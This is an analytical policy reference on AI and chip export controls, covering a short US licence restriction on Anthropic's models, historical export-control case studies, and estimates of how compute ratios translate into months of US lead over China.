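Customers everywhere can lose access to a model served over the internet within hours, and regain it just as quickly, whereas a chip that has reached China keeps working whatever Washington decides later. The government also needs far fewer inspectors to control a model than to control chips, because one company controls access to it. Businesses that used Fable 5 through large cloud providers lost it at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers.

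The licence requirement was fast but poorly targeted. A chip exporter can check a delivery address, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality while they were using its models. The order also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic's American offices. Rozenshtein warns that this could bar the people best able to fix a security problem, and that a lasting rule would make it harder for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

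The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities, so foreign customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 throughout. They could also download open-weight models, which no government can recall once people have copies, just as no government could recall encryption code that was already abroad.

These substitutes are not equally good. In July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published an assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on how far countries can build their own AI capability, report these results:

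| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Ran its own code inside the target program (41 tasks) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed that attack, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects Mythos 5 more closely than Fable 5. A foreign security team that lost access to Mythos would have given up a great deal of capability by moving to Kimi K3. An ordinary Fable customer might have lost much less, because Fable's classifiers already refused most hacking requests.

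### What customers and allied governments did

Legion told the court that each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and sidelined its engineers, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions, which left even the approved American defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

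G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the first letter. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the different treatment of non-American users. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The shutdown supports him, since Americans lost access too. But the order applied only to foreigners, and when the department began to make exceptions, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Allies could therefore conclude that they were a lower priority, even without suspecting hostile intent.

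Woodward and Rogoyski think the main consequence is that allies now have to treat access to leading models as something Washington can revoke. They compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries could do the same with AI, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind leading models.

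The paper therefore recommends a cheaper fallback, in which a government signs contracts with at least two suppliers and stores an open-weight model at home with enough chips to run it. A government could set this up for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would need the chips as well as the weights, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. In July the US government was also considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which could put the fallback under American influence too.

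It is unclear whether many customers left. CEPA, a Washington think tank, claims that European and Asian customers now look to other suppliers, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models benefit. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says only that countries may turn to Chinese products. There seem to be no published figures on customers who switched because of the order. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because Chinese open-weight models were already gaining users and Moonshot released Kimi K3 only two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that they are generalising from a single case.

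### When withholding a model delays a rival

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare keeping an AI model under its developer's control with publishing its weights. Groups that the developer shuts out look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign competitor. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, written λ (lambda), so that after *t* years:

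**chance of having a substitute = 1 − e^(−λt)**

Publication gives everyone access at once, so it raises a group's chance of having access by e^(−λt), the probability that the group would otherwise still lack it. The table applies these formulas to Commey's baseline rates, which are assumed, not measured.

| Group | λ per year | Substitute within 18 days | Substitute within a year | Gain from publication at one year |
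|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 5% | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 3% | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100 points |

Withholding a model gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. A state with its own AI industry and spies probably finds them faster than a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software. Withholding delays a rival that has no such routes to a substitute, but it delays only the defenders if the rival already has an equivalent model.

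This does not mean that developers should publish their models. Publication helps opportunistic attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get the capability. Nobody can take the weights back once they are published. Commey also compares two intermediate policies and finds that each of the four policies is best under some assumptions.

The June order was harsher than the controlled access in this comparison because it shut out even vetted defenders for two weeks. At Commey's rates, hardly anyone who depended on the models would have found an equivalent within 18 days, so friendly users lost nearly the whole period of use. Chinese developers could keep working with their own models. They may have lost a chance to distil Fable 5, but an 18-day delay would be too small to detect in estimates of the Chinese lag, which differ by months.

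The releases that followed resemble one of Commey's intermediate policies, the "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. They gain a head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

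Fortune (2026) called the American arrangements in July a licensing regime in all but name, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went. When the June controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over Mythos access for its foreign partners. The government had not published the criteria that determined how long a British or Japanese security team had to wait.

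## Why some controls preserved a lead and others did not

The licence requirement on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The older controls ran for 12 to 52 years, long enough to compare their effects. The table marks confidence in each entry, except durations, as high (H), medium (M) or low (L).

| Control | Suppliers outside it | What it covered | Target's absorption | Years | Delay to the target | Cost to the restricting state |
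|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons knowledge, 1946–1958 | None selling, but spies had the design (H) | Copyable knowledge, and materials (H) | Strong (H) | 12 | Soviet bomb: little or none (M); British bomb: some, unmeasured (L) | Duplicated work among allies, unmeasured (M) |
| Reactors and enrichment, since 1974 | Several, mostly European at first (H) | Machines, and designs that leaked (H) | Strong in Pakistan, weak in Libya (M) | 52 | Probably years in some countries (L) | A modest number of sales (M) |
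| Computers, chips and machine tools, 1949–1994 | Few, because the allies took part (M) | Mostly machines (H) | Weak in civilian industry, better in military industry (M) | 45 | An unknown part of a 2–5 year lead in electronics (L) | $9.3 billion in 1985 (L) |
| Encryption, 1976–2000 | Many (H) | Copyable knowledge (H) | Strong, since users needed little skill (M) | 24 | Almost none for determined users (M); unmeasured for everyone else (L) | Sales by specialist security firms (M) |
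| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Several, mostly European (H) | Machines and technical advice (H) | Strong (M) | 15 | Possibly some, no estimate (L) | About $588 million a year in 2003–2006, by the firms' own count (M) |
| Supercomputers, 1996–2021 | Few for the fastest processors, until China made its own (M) | Machines (H) | Strong (H) | 25 | 1–2 years for one machine (M) | Small, apart from one large order (M) |

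The cost of export controls to the state imposing them correlates best with the number of suppliers outside the controls. In nuclear exports, encryption and satellites, foreign firms sold comparable products, and some American exporters lost customers to them. Most of the estimated cost of the Cold War embargo came from American rules that the allies did not share, so foreign competitors took American sales in that case too.

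Delay is harder to link to any feature of the controls, because most of the estimates are rough or missing. CoCom's embargo on the Soviet Union probably caused one of the longer delays. It is also the only case in which few outsiders sold the goods, the goods were mostly machines, and the target used technology badly. The supercomputer controls on China were similar, except that China absorbed technology well, and the only identified delay is one or two years for a single machine. This comparison supports the argument that poor absorption held the Soviet Union back. However, CoCom restricted whole industries while the supercomputer rules covered a few buyers, which may also explain the difference in delay.

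How long a control lasted is weak evidence of whether it worked. A government may keep a control because it is effective or because no official wants to be blamed for lifting it.

The table also covers little of what Gallagher and colleagues call cooperative management, an alternative to denial in which states trade a technology on agreed terms and accept inspections. Only the nuclear export rules in the table include much of this approach. Gallagher and colleagues judge that such arrangements in the nuclear field were weaker than some governments wanted, but more stable and successful than Cold War attempts to deny conventional military technology.

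### Which cases people remember

A company that loses a contract because of an export control has good reason to tell Congress and the newspapers. A rival state that fails to build something because of one usually keeps quiet, and the restricting state may not learn of the failure or may classify what it knows. Histories of export controls therefore probably overrepresent controls that failed.

Well-known cases could give a very distorted picture of how often controls work. Suppose that ten of twenty controls worked, but that eight of the failures and only two of the successes became well known. Failures would then make up eight of the ten well-known cases, but only half of all the controls.

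James Lewis of CEPA has published a list that may have this problem. He describes six American controls, on technologies from machine tools to drones, that he says sacrificed a global lead "without affecting opponent capabilities". He mentions "a few successes" in one sentence, with military jet engine components as the only example.

His list has no figures, and several of his examples are weaker than he suggests. He writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption rules ended, but American firms still dominated the software market in early 1999. He blames the satellite rules for lost market share, but that share had recovered before the rules changed. He says that tighter controls drove American machine tool makers out of business, but he does not consider Japanese competition.

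The choice of cases can also make controls look more effective than they were, because officials choose which successes to publicise. A fairer method would be to pick entries at random from an old control list and trace what happened to each. Thermal cameras, large drones and jet engines offer a partial check on the usual cases, although they are not a random sample either.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera makes an image from the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works in darkness. Armies use thermal cameras to aim weapons, and firefighters use them in burning buildings. The main component is a focal plane array, a grid of tiny detectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) surveyed 45 American makers and sellers of night vision equipment.

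The American share of world exports fell from an estimated 18.6 per cent in 2002 to 8.2 per cent in 2010, based on customs codes that also cover other goods. The value of American exports rose in most of those years, but other countries' exports grew faster. China and South Korea gained the most. The European Union's share also fell, even though its companies could sell to many friendly countries without individual licences, so American rules cannot explain the whole decline.

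American companies named 106 foreign competitors in 23 countries, including eight in China. France allowed its makers to sell arrays to Chinese customers. China could therefore buy from abroad as well as from its own companies. The bureau's findings include no estimate of how much the controls delayed China, if at all.

The controls affected what American firms could sell. Most uncooled arrays, the cheaper kind, came under ITAR, and the companies exported only hundreds of dual-use arrays between 2007 and 2010. In 2010 alone they exported 74,098 uncooled cameras, many of which came under the looser Commerce Department rules. Array exports were lower partly because makers sell many arrays inside finished cameras, but some companies said that ITAR deterred foreign buyers.

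In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed most licence requirements for basic uncooled cameras going to civilian buyers in the European Union, Japan and several other friendly countries. Exports of dual-use uncooled cameras rose by 68 per cent the following year. Sales inside the United States jumped too, so growing demand probably explains part of the increase.

### Large drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987, is an informal understanding among 35 mostly Western states, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed Military Systems*. Members restrict exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, including large drones. The United States usually refused to sell large armed drones. China is not a formal member, and Horowitz and colleagues report its claim that the drones it exports fall just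 below the limit.

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to just one country in those years. Inkstick's *Unmanned and Uncontrolled* lists six European buyers of American armed drones, perhaps because it covers other years or counts aircraft delivered without weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade, counted 220 drones that China delivered to 16 countries over about a decade, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

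CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concludes that American restraint did not significantly slow the spread of drones, because buyers could turn to China or Israel. These figures support that view but do not prove it, since even more countries might have obtained armed drones if Washington had sold them freely. The restraint may also have changed which countries got them, because few of China's customers are democracies. But *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that a country's type of government helps explain whether it seeks or obtains armed drones, so the buyers might have differed anyway.

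CEPA's Lewis adds that Turkey built its own drone industry because Washington refused to sell to it. Turkey supplied drones that helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020. The refusal probably mattered, but Turkey was also fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party and had its own reasons to want drones that no foreign government could withhold. The United States lost customers and influence over how buyers used their drones, but none of this evidence shows that it fell behind in drone technology.

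### Jet engines

China's fighter engines are the best-known example of a long lag. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019, *International Security*) reports that China spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. Experts cited in the article still put Chinese engines one to two generations behind the leading foreign ones. At one point, China's engines for its copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original. Three of the four J-20 stealth fighters that China flew at a 2018 air show had Russian engines. All this evidence dates from 2019 or earlier.

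Lewis attributes China's lag in aircraft engines to export controls on know-how, while Gilli and Gilli attribute it to the difficulty of the technology. China had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s and later built Russian fighters under licence. Most of the world's large engine makers also set up operations in China. A shortage of examples to copy therefore cannot explain much of the lag.

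Export controls may still have kept China from acquiring the most valuable skills. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that the controls prevent companies and other countries from passing on technology voluntarily. China never had unrestricted help from Western engineers with military engines, so nobody knows how much faster it would have learned with that help.

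### Have weapons become harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli use the engines as part of a broader argument that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the imitator already has the industry to use foreign designs and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each part has to work with the others, and a tiny error can destroy the aircraft. Much of the knowledge needed to prevent such errors is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. Even the inventor can lose this knowledge. In the 1990s and in 2005, the US Navy failed to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads because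 it had few records and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" relies mainly on a comparison of two rising powers. Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought, launched in 1906, within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German gunnery was about as accurate as British, with 2.3 per cent of German shells and 2.45 per cent of British ones hitting their targets. China had far more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Yet China's J-20 fighter, which entered service in 2017, was easier to detect than the F-22 and had weaker engines.

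The evidence from the J-20 and the F-22 is mixed. The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, roughly as long as the F-22, although China started with a much weaker aircraft industry. Gilli and Gilli write that copying saved China only 14 to 20 per cent on each aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, questioned whether the Dreadnought and the F-22 were comparable innovations. Gilli and Gilli answered his objection in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019).

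Political scientists told Gilli and Gilli that a government that is determined enough will find a way. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills take a very long time to learn however much a country wants them, and that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s. The engine record supports him up to 2019. James Lewis had taken a different view in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*. He thought manufacturing no longer held China back, though its own research was still too weak for it to build modern weapons in most areas.

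A country can also weaken its rival's advantage without copying its weapons. A long-range anti-ship missile costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the newest American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli answered that the United States had also exploited a rival's weak points, since its B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences. He added that China was also buying carriers and fighters, so it either doubted its missiles or was wasting money. Even if he is right, China could still take the lead in missiles. According to Trimble, in *The Weekly Debrief*, China has since 2015 deployed a weapon with a longer range than Raytheon's most advanced air-to-air missile, and it fielded a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon before the United States did.

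Another gap in the argument is that a state can buy a technology without having mastered it. Most countries with new armed drones had bought them. Azerbaijan used drones to great effect in 2020, a year after Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because reliable drones were hard to develop.

If Gilli and Gilli are right about the most complex weapons, export controls deserve less credit for the American lead, part of which would survive without them. Controls on machines and practical help would also matter more than controls on documents. Soviet spies obtained information on quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet factories could not use it until they had imported milling machines. The argument does not apply to old designs that remain useful, such as the basic centrifuge, which became easier to build as ordinary industry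 improved.

### What the record supports

The nine cases support five conditions. Some cases count more than once, because they contain several controls or technologies.

| Condition | Cases in support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The restricting state loses customers when others sell a comparable product | 5: nuclear exports, encryption, satellites, thermal cameras, drones | Other causes explain much of the lost market share |
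| A control delays the target when all the main suppliers refuse to sell, or there is only one | 3: the Soviet embargo, reprocessing plants, Intel processors for Tianhe-2 | The length of delay is disputed or unknown in two |
| Copyable designs escape | 3: the atomic bomb, encryption, centrifuges | Targets may still need years to build factories |
| A target stays behind when it lacks skills that people learn through practice | 2: Soviet chips, Chinese jet engines | It might have lagged without a control |
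| Easier rules for friendly countries reduce the cost | 3: Cold War trade, satellites, thermal cameras | Nobody has measured the saving |

Nine cases are too few to rank these five conditions by importance, though a case can show that a condition plausibly mattered. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The conditions also tend to occur together, as they did in the Soviet embargo, and most estimates of the delays are guesses.

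## How far the historical record applies to AI compute

AI compute resembles both the machines that earlier export controls made hard to get and the designs that spread despite those controls. Few companies can make the chips, but customers can rent them from another country, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

### Features shared with earlier cases

| Feature of AI compute | Closest earlier case | Effect on a control |
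|---|---|---|
| Chips are physical goods | Soviet machine tools | Helps, because China needs very large numbers |
| Few companies make them | Intel processors for Tianhe-2 | Helps until Chinese makers catch up |
| They soon become outdated | Supercomputers in the 1990s | Helps against stockpiles, but the limits need frequent revision |
| Customers can rent them | None | Hurts, unless governments license access |
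| Smugglers can carry them | Cold War computers | Hurts |
| Users can copy trained models | Encryption software | Hurts |
| China absorbs technology well | Chinese supercomputers | Hurts |

Chips are easier to keep from China than machine tools were to keep from the Soviet Union, mainly because China needs far more of them. A shipyard in Leningrad needed only a few milling machines to make quieter propellers, whereas Tencent's cancelled lease with Oracle was for 100,000 chips. China can therefore remain short of chips even if many smuggling attempts succeed. Chinese buyers also lack alternative suppliers like the French and Israeli ones they had for satellites. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that TSMC makes the best chips in Taiwan with equipment from the United States and its allies.

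Centrifuges built from a design stolen in the 1970s could still enrich uranium decades later. AI chips become outdated much faster, so a smuggler who supplied China in 2023 has to keep supplying newer ones. But rapid progress also undermined the 1990s export limits on computer speed, because ordinary computers kept reaching them. The US government has so far loosened its AI chip limits mostly by choice, rather than because ordinary chips had reached them.

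Renting out chips does not have to weaken a control. James Lewis of CEPA recalls that American officials preferred companies to sell satellite images as a service instead of exporting the imaging satellites, because this gave the government more control over access. He adds that the caution over imaging satellites helped foreign competitors to grow. A company that rents out chips can check its customers and cut them off, which nobody can do once a chip is in a Chinese data centre. However, a customer who has already trained a model can keep a copy of it.

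Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, applies the test that Congress set for controls on emerging technologies. Officials must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how the control affects its development in the United States, and how well the control limits its spread. Cremean concludes that chip controls might bring marginal short-term benefits but could be counterproductive overall, and that controls on AI software would achieve little. The conclusion about software fits the encryption case. But a copied model still needs chips to run, so chip controls can limit how widely a country uses a model even after it has obtained a copy.

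China's ability to absorb technology is the largest difference from the Soviet case. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, China as dominant in raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, and the two sides as equal in AI models. Other estimates put China six months behind in models. Either way, Chinese companies have done far more with scarce chips than Soviet industry did with smuggled computers, so the Soviet lag is a poor guide to how long controls can delay China.

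### Do AI controls repeat the satellite and encryption errors?

Lewis thinks the historical record does apply to AI compute. In his view, technology has spread so widely over thirty years that the United States is much less able to deny its opponents meaningful military improvements. He accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but not by enough to give the United States an advantage or make up for the damage to American industry. He expects the chip controls to leave China with stronger AI and chip industries.

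Export controls on satellites and encryption are weak precedents for controls on AI chips. Those earlier controls cost American firms sales because foreign companies offered comparable products, whereas no company outside China now offers Chinese buyers a substitute for Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia has also sold all the chips it can make to customers in other countries, while satellite makers had no other customers waiting to buy.

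Lewis's comparison with the computer controls of the 1990s is better, because buyers got around those limits by linking slower machines, much as Huawei does now. But ordinary processors were plentiful in the 1990s, while Huawei's chips are scarce.

The one success he names, military jet engine components, depended on withholding know-how as much as products. In that respect it resembles the controls on chip-making tools more than those on chips, so his own reasoning gives some support to limiting how many chips China can make.

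### Will CoCom's problems be worse this time?

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in the Texas National Security Review in September 2025, Lind and Mastanduno predict that the chip controls will suffer from CoCom's three main problems: a growing list of controlled goods, leakage of those goods, and disputes among allies. They expect the disputes to be worse this time because China is central to the world economy, as the Soviet Union never was, and because America's allies see China as a less direct threat. European and East Asian countries have more trade to lose than the United States and less security to gain.

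The first two predictions have held up well. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, promised a "high fence" around a "small yard" of critical technologies. The rules have since spread from chips to foreign-made products, overseas affiliates and rented compute. Smuggling and renting have together supplied a large part of China's computing power.

The evidence on allied cooperation is mixed. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the October 2022 rules pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will, and both still resist parts of the rules. Yet no EUV machine has reached China. CoCom had to keep seventeen governments in agreement about whole industries, while controls on advanced chips depend mainly on the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

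Lind and Mastanduno describe the semiconductor industry as a nearly ideal setting for this kind of pressure. They see time as the greatest difficulty, because the target adapts while the coalition weakens. Their argument is therefore more convincing as a forecast for the 2030s than as a judgement on the next two years. They also warn against taking comfort from a lead, since the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military opponent even though its technology trailed American technology from the 1970s.

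### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known opponent of tighter controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes the argument he shared with other technology executives, that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Huang also had a commercial motive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how he courted governments in Washington, Taipei and Beijing with the aim of protecting Nvidia's Chinese sales.

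The history of uranium enrichment supports part of his case, since the United States lost influence as foreign customers turned to other suppliers. But a supplier can use a customer's dependence as leverage only by threatening to stop selling, and each threat gives the customer another reason to buy elsewhere.

The customer also has to be willing to depend on the supplier. In September 2025 China's internet regulator ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed and that the company could serve a market only if the country wanted it to.

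Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imported American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. The executive wanted the chips, and so had a reason to say this. If the claim is true, though, selling China the chips would give it more compute without creating the dependence Huang hoped for.

Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" and "very, very close". Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures, but thought major bottlenecks remained. The gap in total output looks much wider. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* makes what it calls a very aggressive assumption, that Huawei's production will rise from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Even then,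 the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is growing faster. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its generous assumption about Huawei favours the opposing case.

Huang's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If China really is very close, American sales can't keep it dependent for long. If it is far behind, the controls have not yet done much to make it self-reliant.

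Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a different objection. According to Analytics India Magazine, he accepts that spreading American technology abroad may make sense for products such as network equipment, but thinks AI is too powerful to treat the same way. On this view, keeping China as a customer would not justify selling it chips that helped it build the most capable models.

### What a compute ratio means in months

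These arguments compare quantities of compute, but what matters for the lead is time. A rough conversion starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose that American effective compute is *r* times China's and grows by a factor of *g* each year. The United States then passed China's present level this many years ago, where ln is the natural logarithm:

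**lag = ln(*r*) ÷ ln(*g*)**

If each year training compute grows fivefold and better algorithms make each unit three times as productive, *g* is 15. A sixfold advantage gives 1.79 ÷ 2.71 = 0.66 years, or about eight months. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios and for faster algorithmic progress.

| US compute as a multiple of China's | Lag if algorithms improve 3x a year | Lag if algorithms improve 6x a year | Lag if China's methods are as old as the models it matches |
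|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5x | 7 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6x | 8 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 7x | 9 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 12x | 11 months | 9 months | 19 months |
| 17x | 13 months | 10 months | 21 months |

Doubling the ratio adds only about three months to the lag at the first rate, whether it goes from 3x to 6x or from 6x to 12x. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag, although each month of lead then contains more progress. Slower growth in training compute lengthens the lag. If compute doubled only every ten months, the slowest rate cited earlier, a sixfold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months instead of eight.

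The first two columns of results assume that Chinese companies learn every better method as soon as American ones do. The last column assumes instead that a Chinese company that matches a year-old American model also uses year-old methods, so only the growth in hardware counts. The earlier calculation for a 16-fold gap gave two to three years because it also counted only hardware growth.

The results are close to some independent estimates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. A sixfold advantage gives six to eight months with shared methods and 13 without. The match may be partly luck, because the formula leaves out several things:

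- **Installed chips are not one training run.** Several competing companies own the American chips, and no single model gets more than a fraction of them. China could narrow the gap by concentrating its chips on one developer, although Chinese-made chips may work less well in large clusters.
- **Distillation** lets Chinese companies gain capability without using as much compute of their own.
- **Spending on use** takes compute away from training. If American companies devote a larger share of their chips to serving customers, their advantage in training is smaller than the total suggests.

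Most of these omissions make the true lag shorter than the formula implies. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States keeps more compute, but China is only three to six months behind through 2028 because it also tries to steal algorithms and finished models.

The formula also provides a check on Anthropic's argument that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in the chip controls and stopping distillation. At the first growth rate, a 12-month lead would require 15 times as much compute as China, and a 24-month lead 225 times as much. If China could not copy American methods, the same leads would require only 5 and 25 times as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China, which implies a lead of 11 months if methods are shared and 18 months if they are not. Anthropic's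 range is therefore plausible only if Washington can slow the spread of methods as well as chips, which is much harder.

### Two policies through 2030

Rhodium Group estimated how American policy would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. In its transactional scenario, Chinese companies can rent American compute only through large American cloud companies. The table adds the lag calculated from the formula, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year.

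| Policy | Chinese chip production | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Grows slowly | 12x (11 months) | 17x (13 months) |
| Strict | Grows quickly | 12x (11 months) | 5x (7 months) |
| Transactional | Grows slowly | 7x (9 months) | 5x (7 months) |
| Transactional | Grows quickly | 7x (9 months) | 3x (5 months) |

Strict enforcement raises the ratio from 6x to 12x in 2027. After that, the result depends increasingly on how many chips China makes. The estimates in months for 2030 are less reliable than those for 2027 because they assume that compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at the same rates.

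If the policy had no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement would leave the United States with a higher ratio in 2030 whether that production grew quickly or slowly. Huang objects that strict enforcement itself makes Chinese production grow. Suppose he is right, and strict controls cause fast growth that a transactional policy would prevent. The ratio in 2030 is then 5x under both policies, but the strict policy gives the United States a larger lead until then. On these figures, his argument depends on what happens later in the 2030s, when the strict policy could leave the United States facing a stronger Chinese chip industry, with fewer Chinese customers for its own.

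The choice therefore depends on when a lead in AI would be most valuable. Rhodium Group connects this to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, which is not yet possible, models would create their successors without human help. If that happened in 2027 or 2028 and gave the first country to achieve it a decisive lead, the early advantage from strict enforcement would matter far more than Chinese chip output in 2030. If the benefits of AI spread gradually over decades, the later chip output might matter more. In the invented example near the start of this reference, the control likewise made the lead longer after two years but shorter after eight.

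Nobody yet knows which production path China will follow. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, according to Brussels Report. News of the Shenzhen prototype came only eight months later, which is a reason to take the faster path seriously.

Export policy can also change the ratio greatly even if Chinese production stays the same. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. Approving exports of the B30A, a more advanced Nvidia chip than the H20, would cut this to less than four times as much. If other American companies sold comparable chips as well, China could come out slightly ahead. These estimates cover extreme cases and count only one year's new chips, so they are not comparable with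 Rhodium Group's ratios.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome lies between its two scenarios, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House. In late November the Commerce Department tightened controls by adding Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List, days after it issued the remote access rule. A policy that keeps changing direction could combine the disadvantages of both scenarios, because China would keep building its own industry while American chips still leaked.

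### Using the lead to slow down

Amodei wants to use the compute lead to make AI development safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that AI's growing role in building new AI could outrun people's ability to control it. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to limit the pace of AI development and repeated that Washington should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

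The controls would increase the delay to China, *D*, and the United States would use some of the added lead time for a deliberate slowdown, *S*. None of the earlier controls had this purpose.

The delays proposed so far are short. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If a 90-day wait held up the next model by the full 90 days, it would shorten the lead by about as much as doubling the compute ratio extends it. One wait would probably shorten the lead by less than that, since researchers could keep using older models, but waits for several models in a row could add up.

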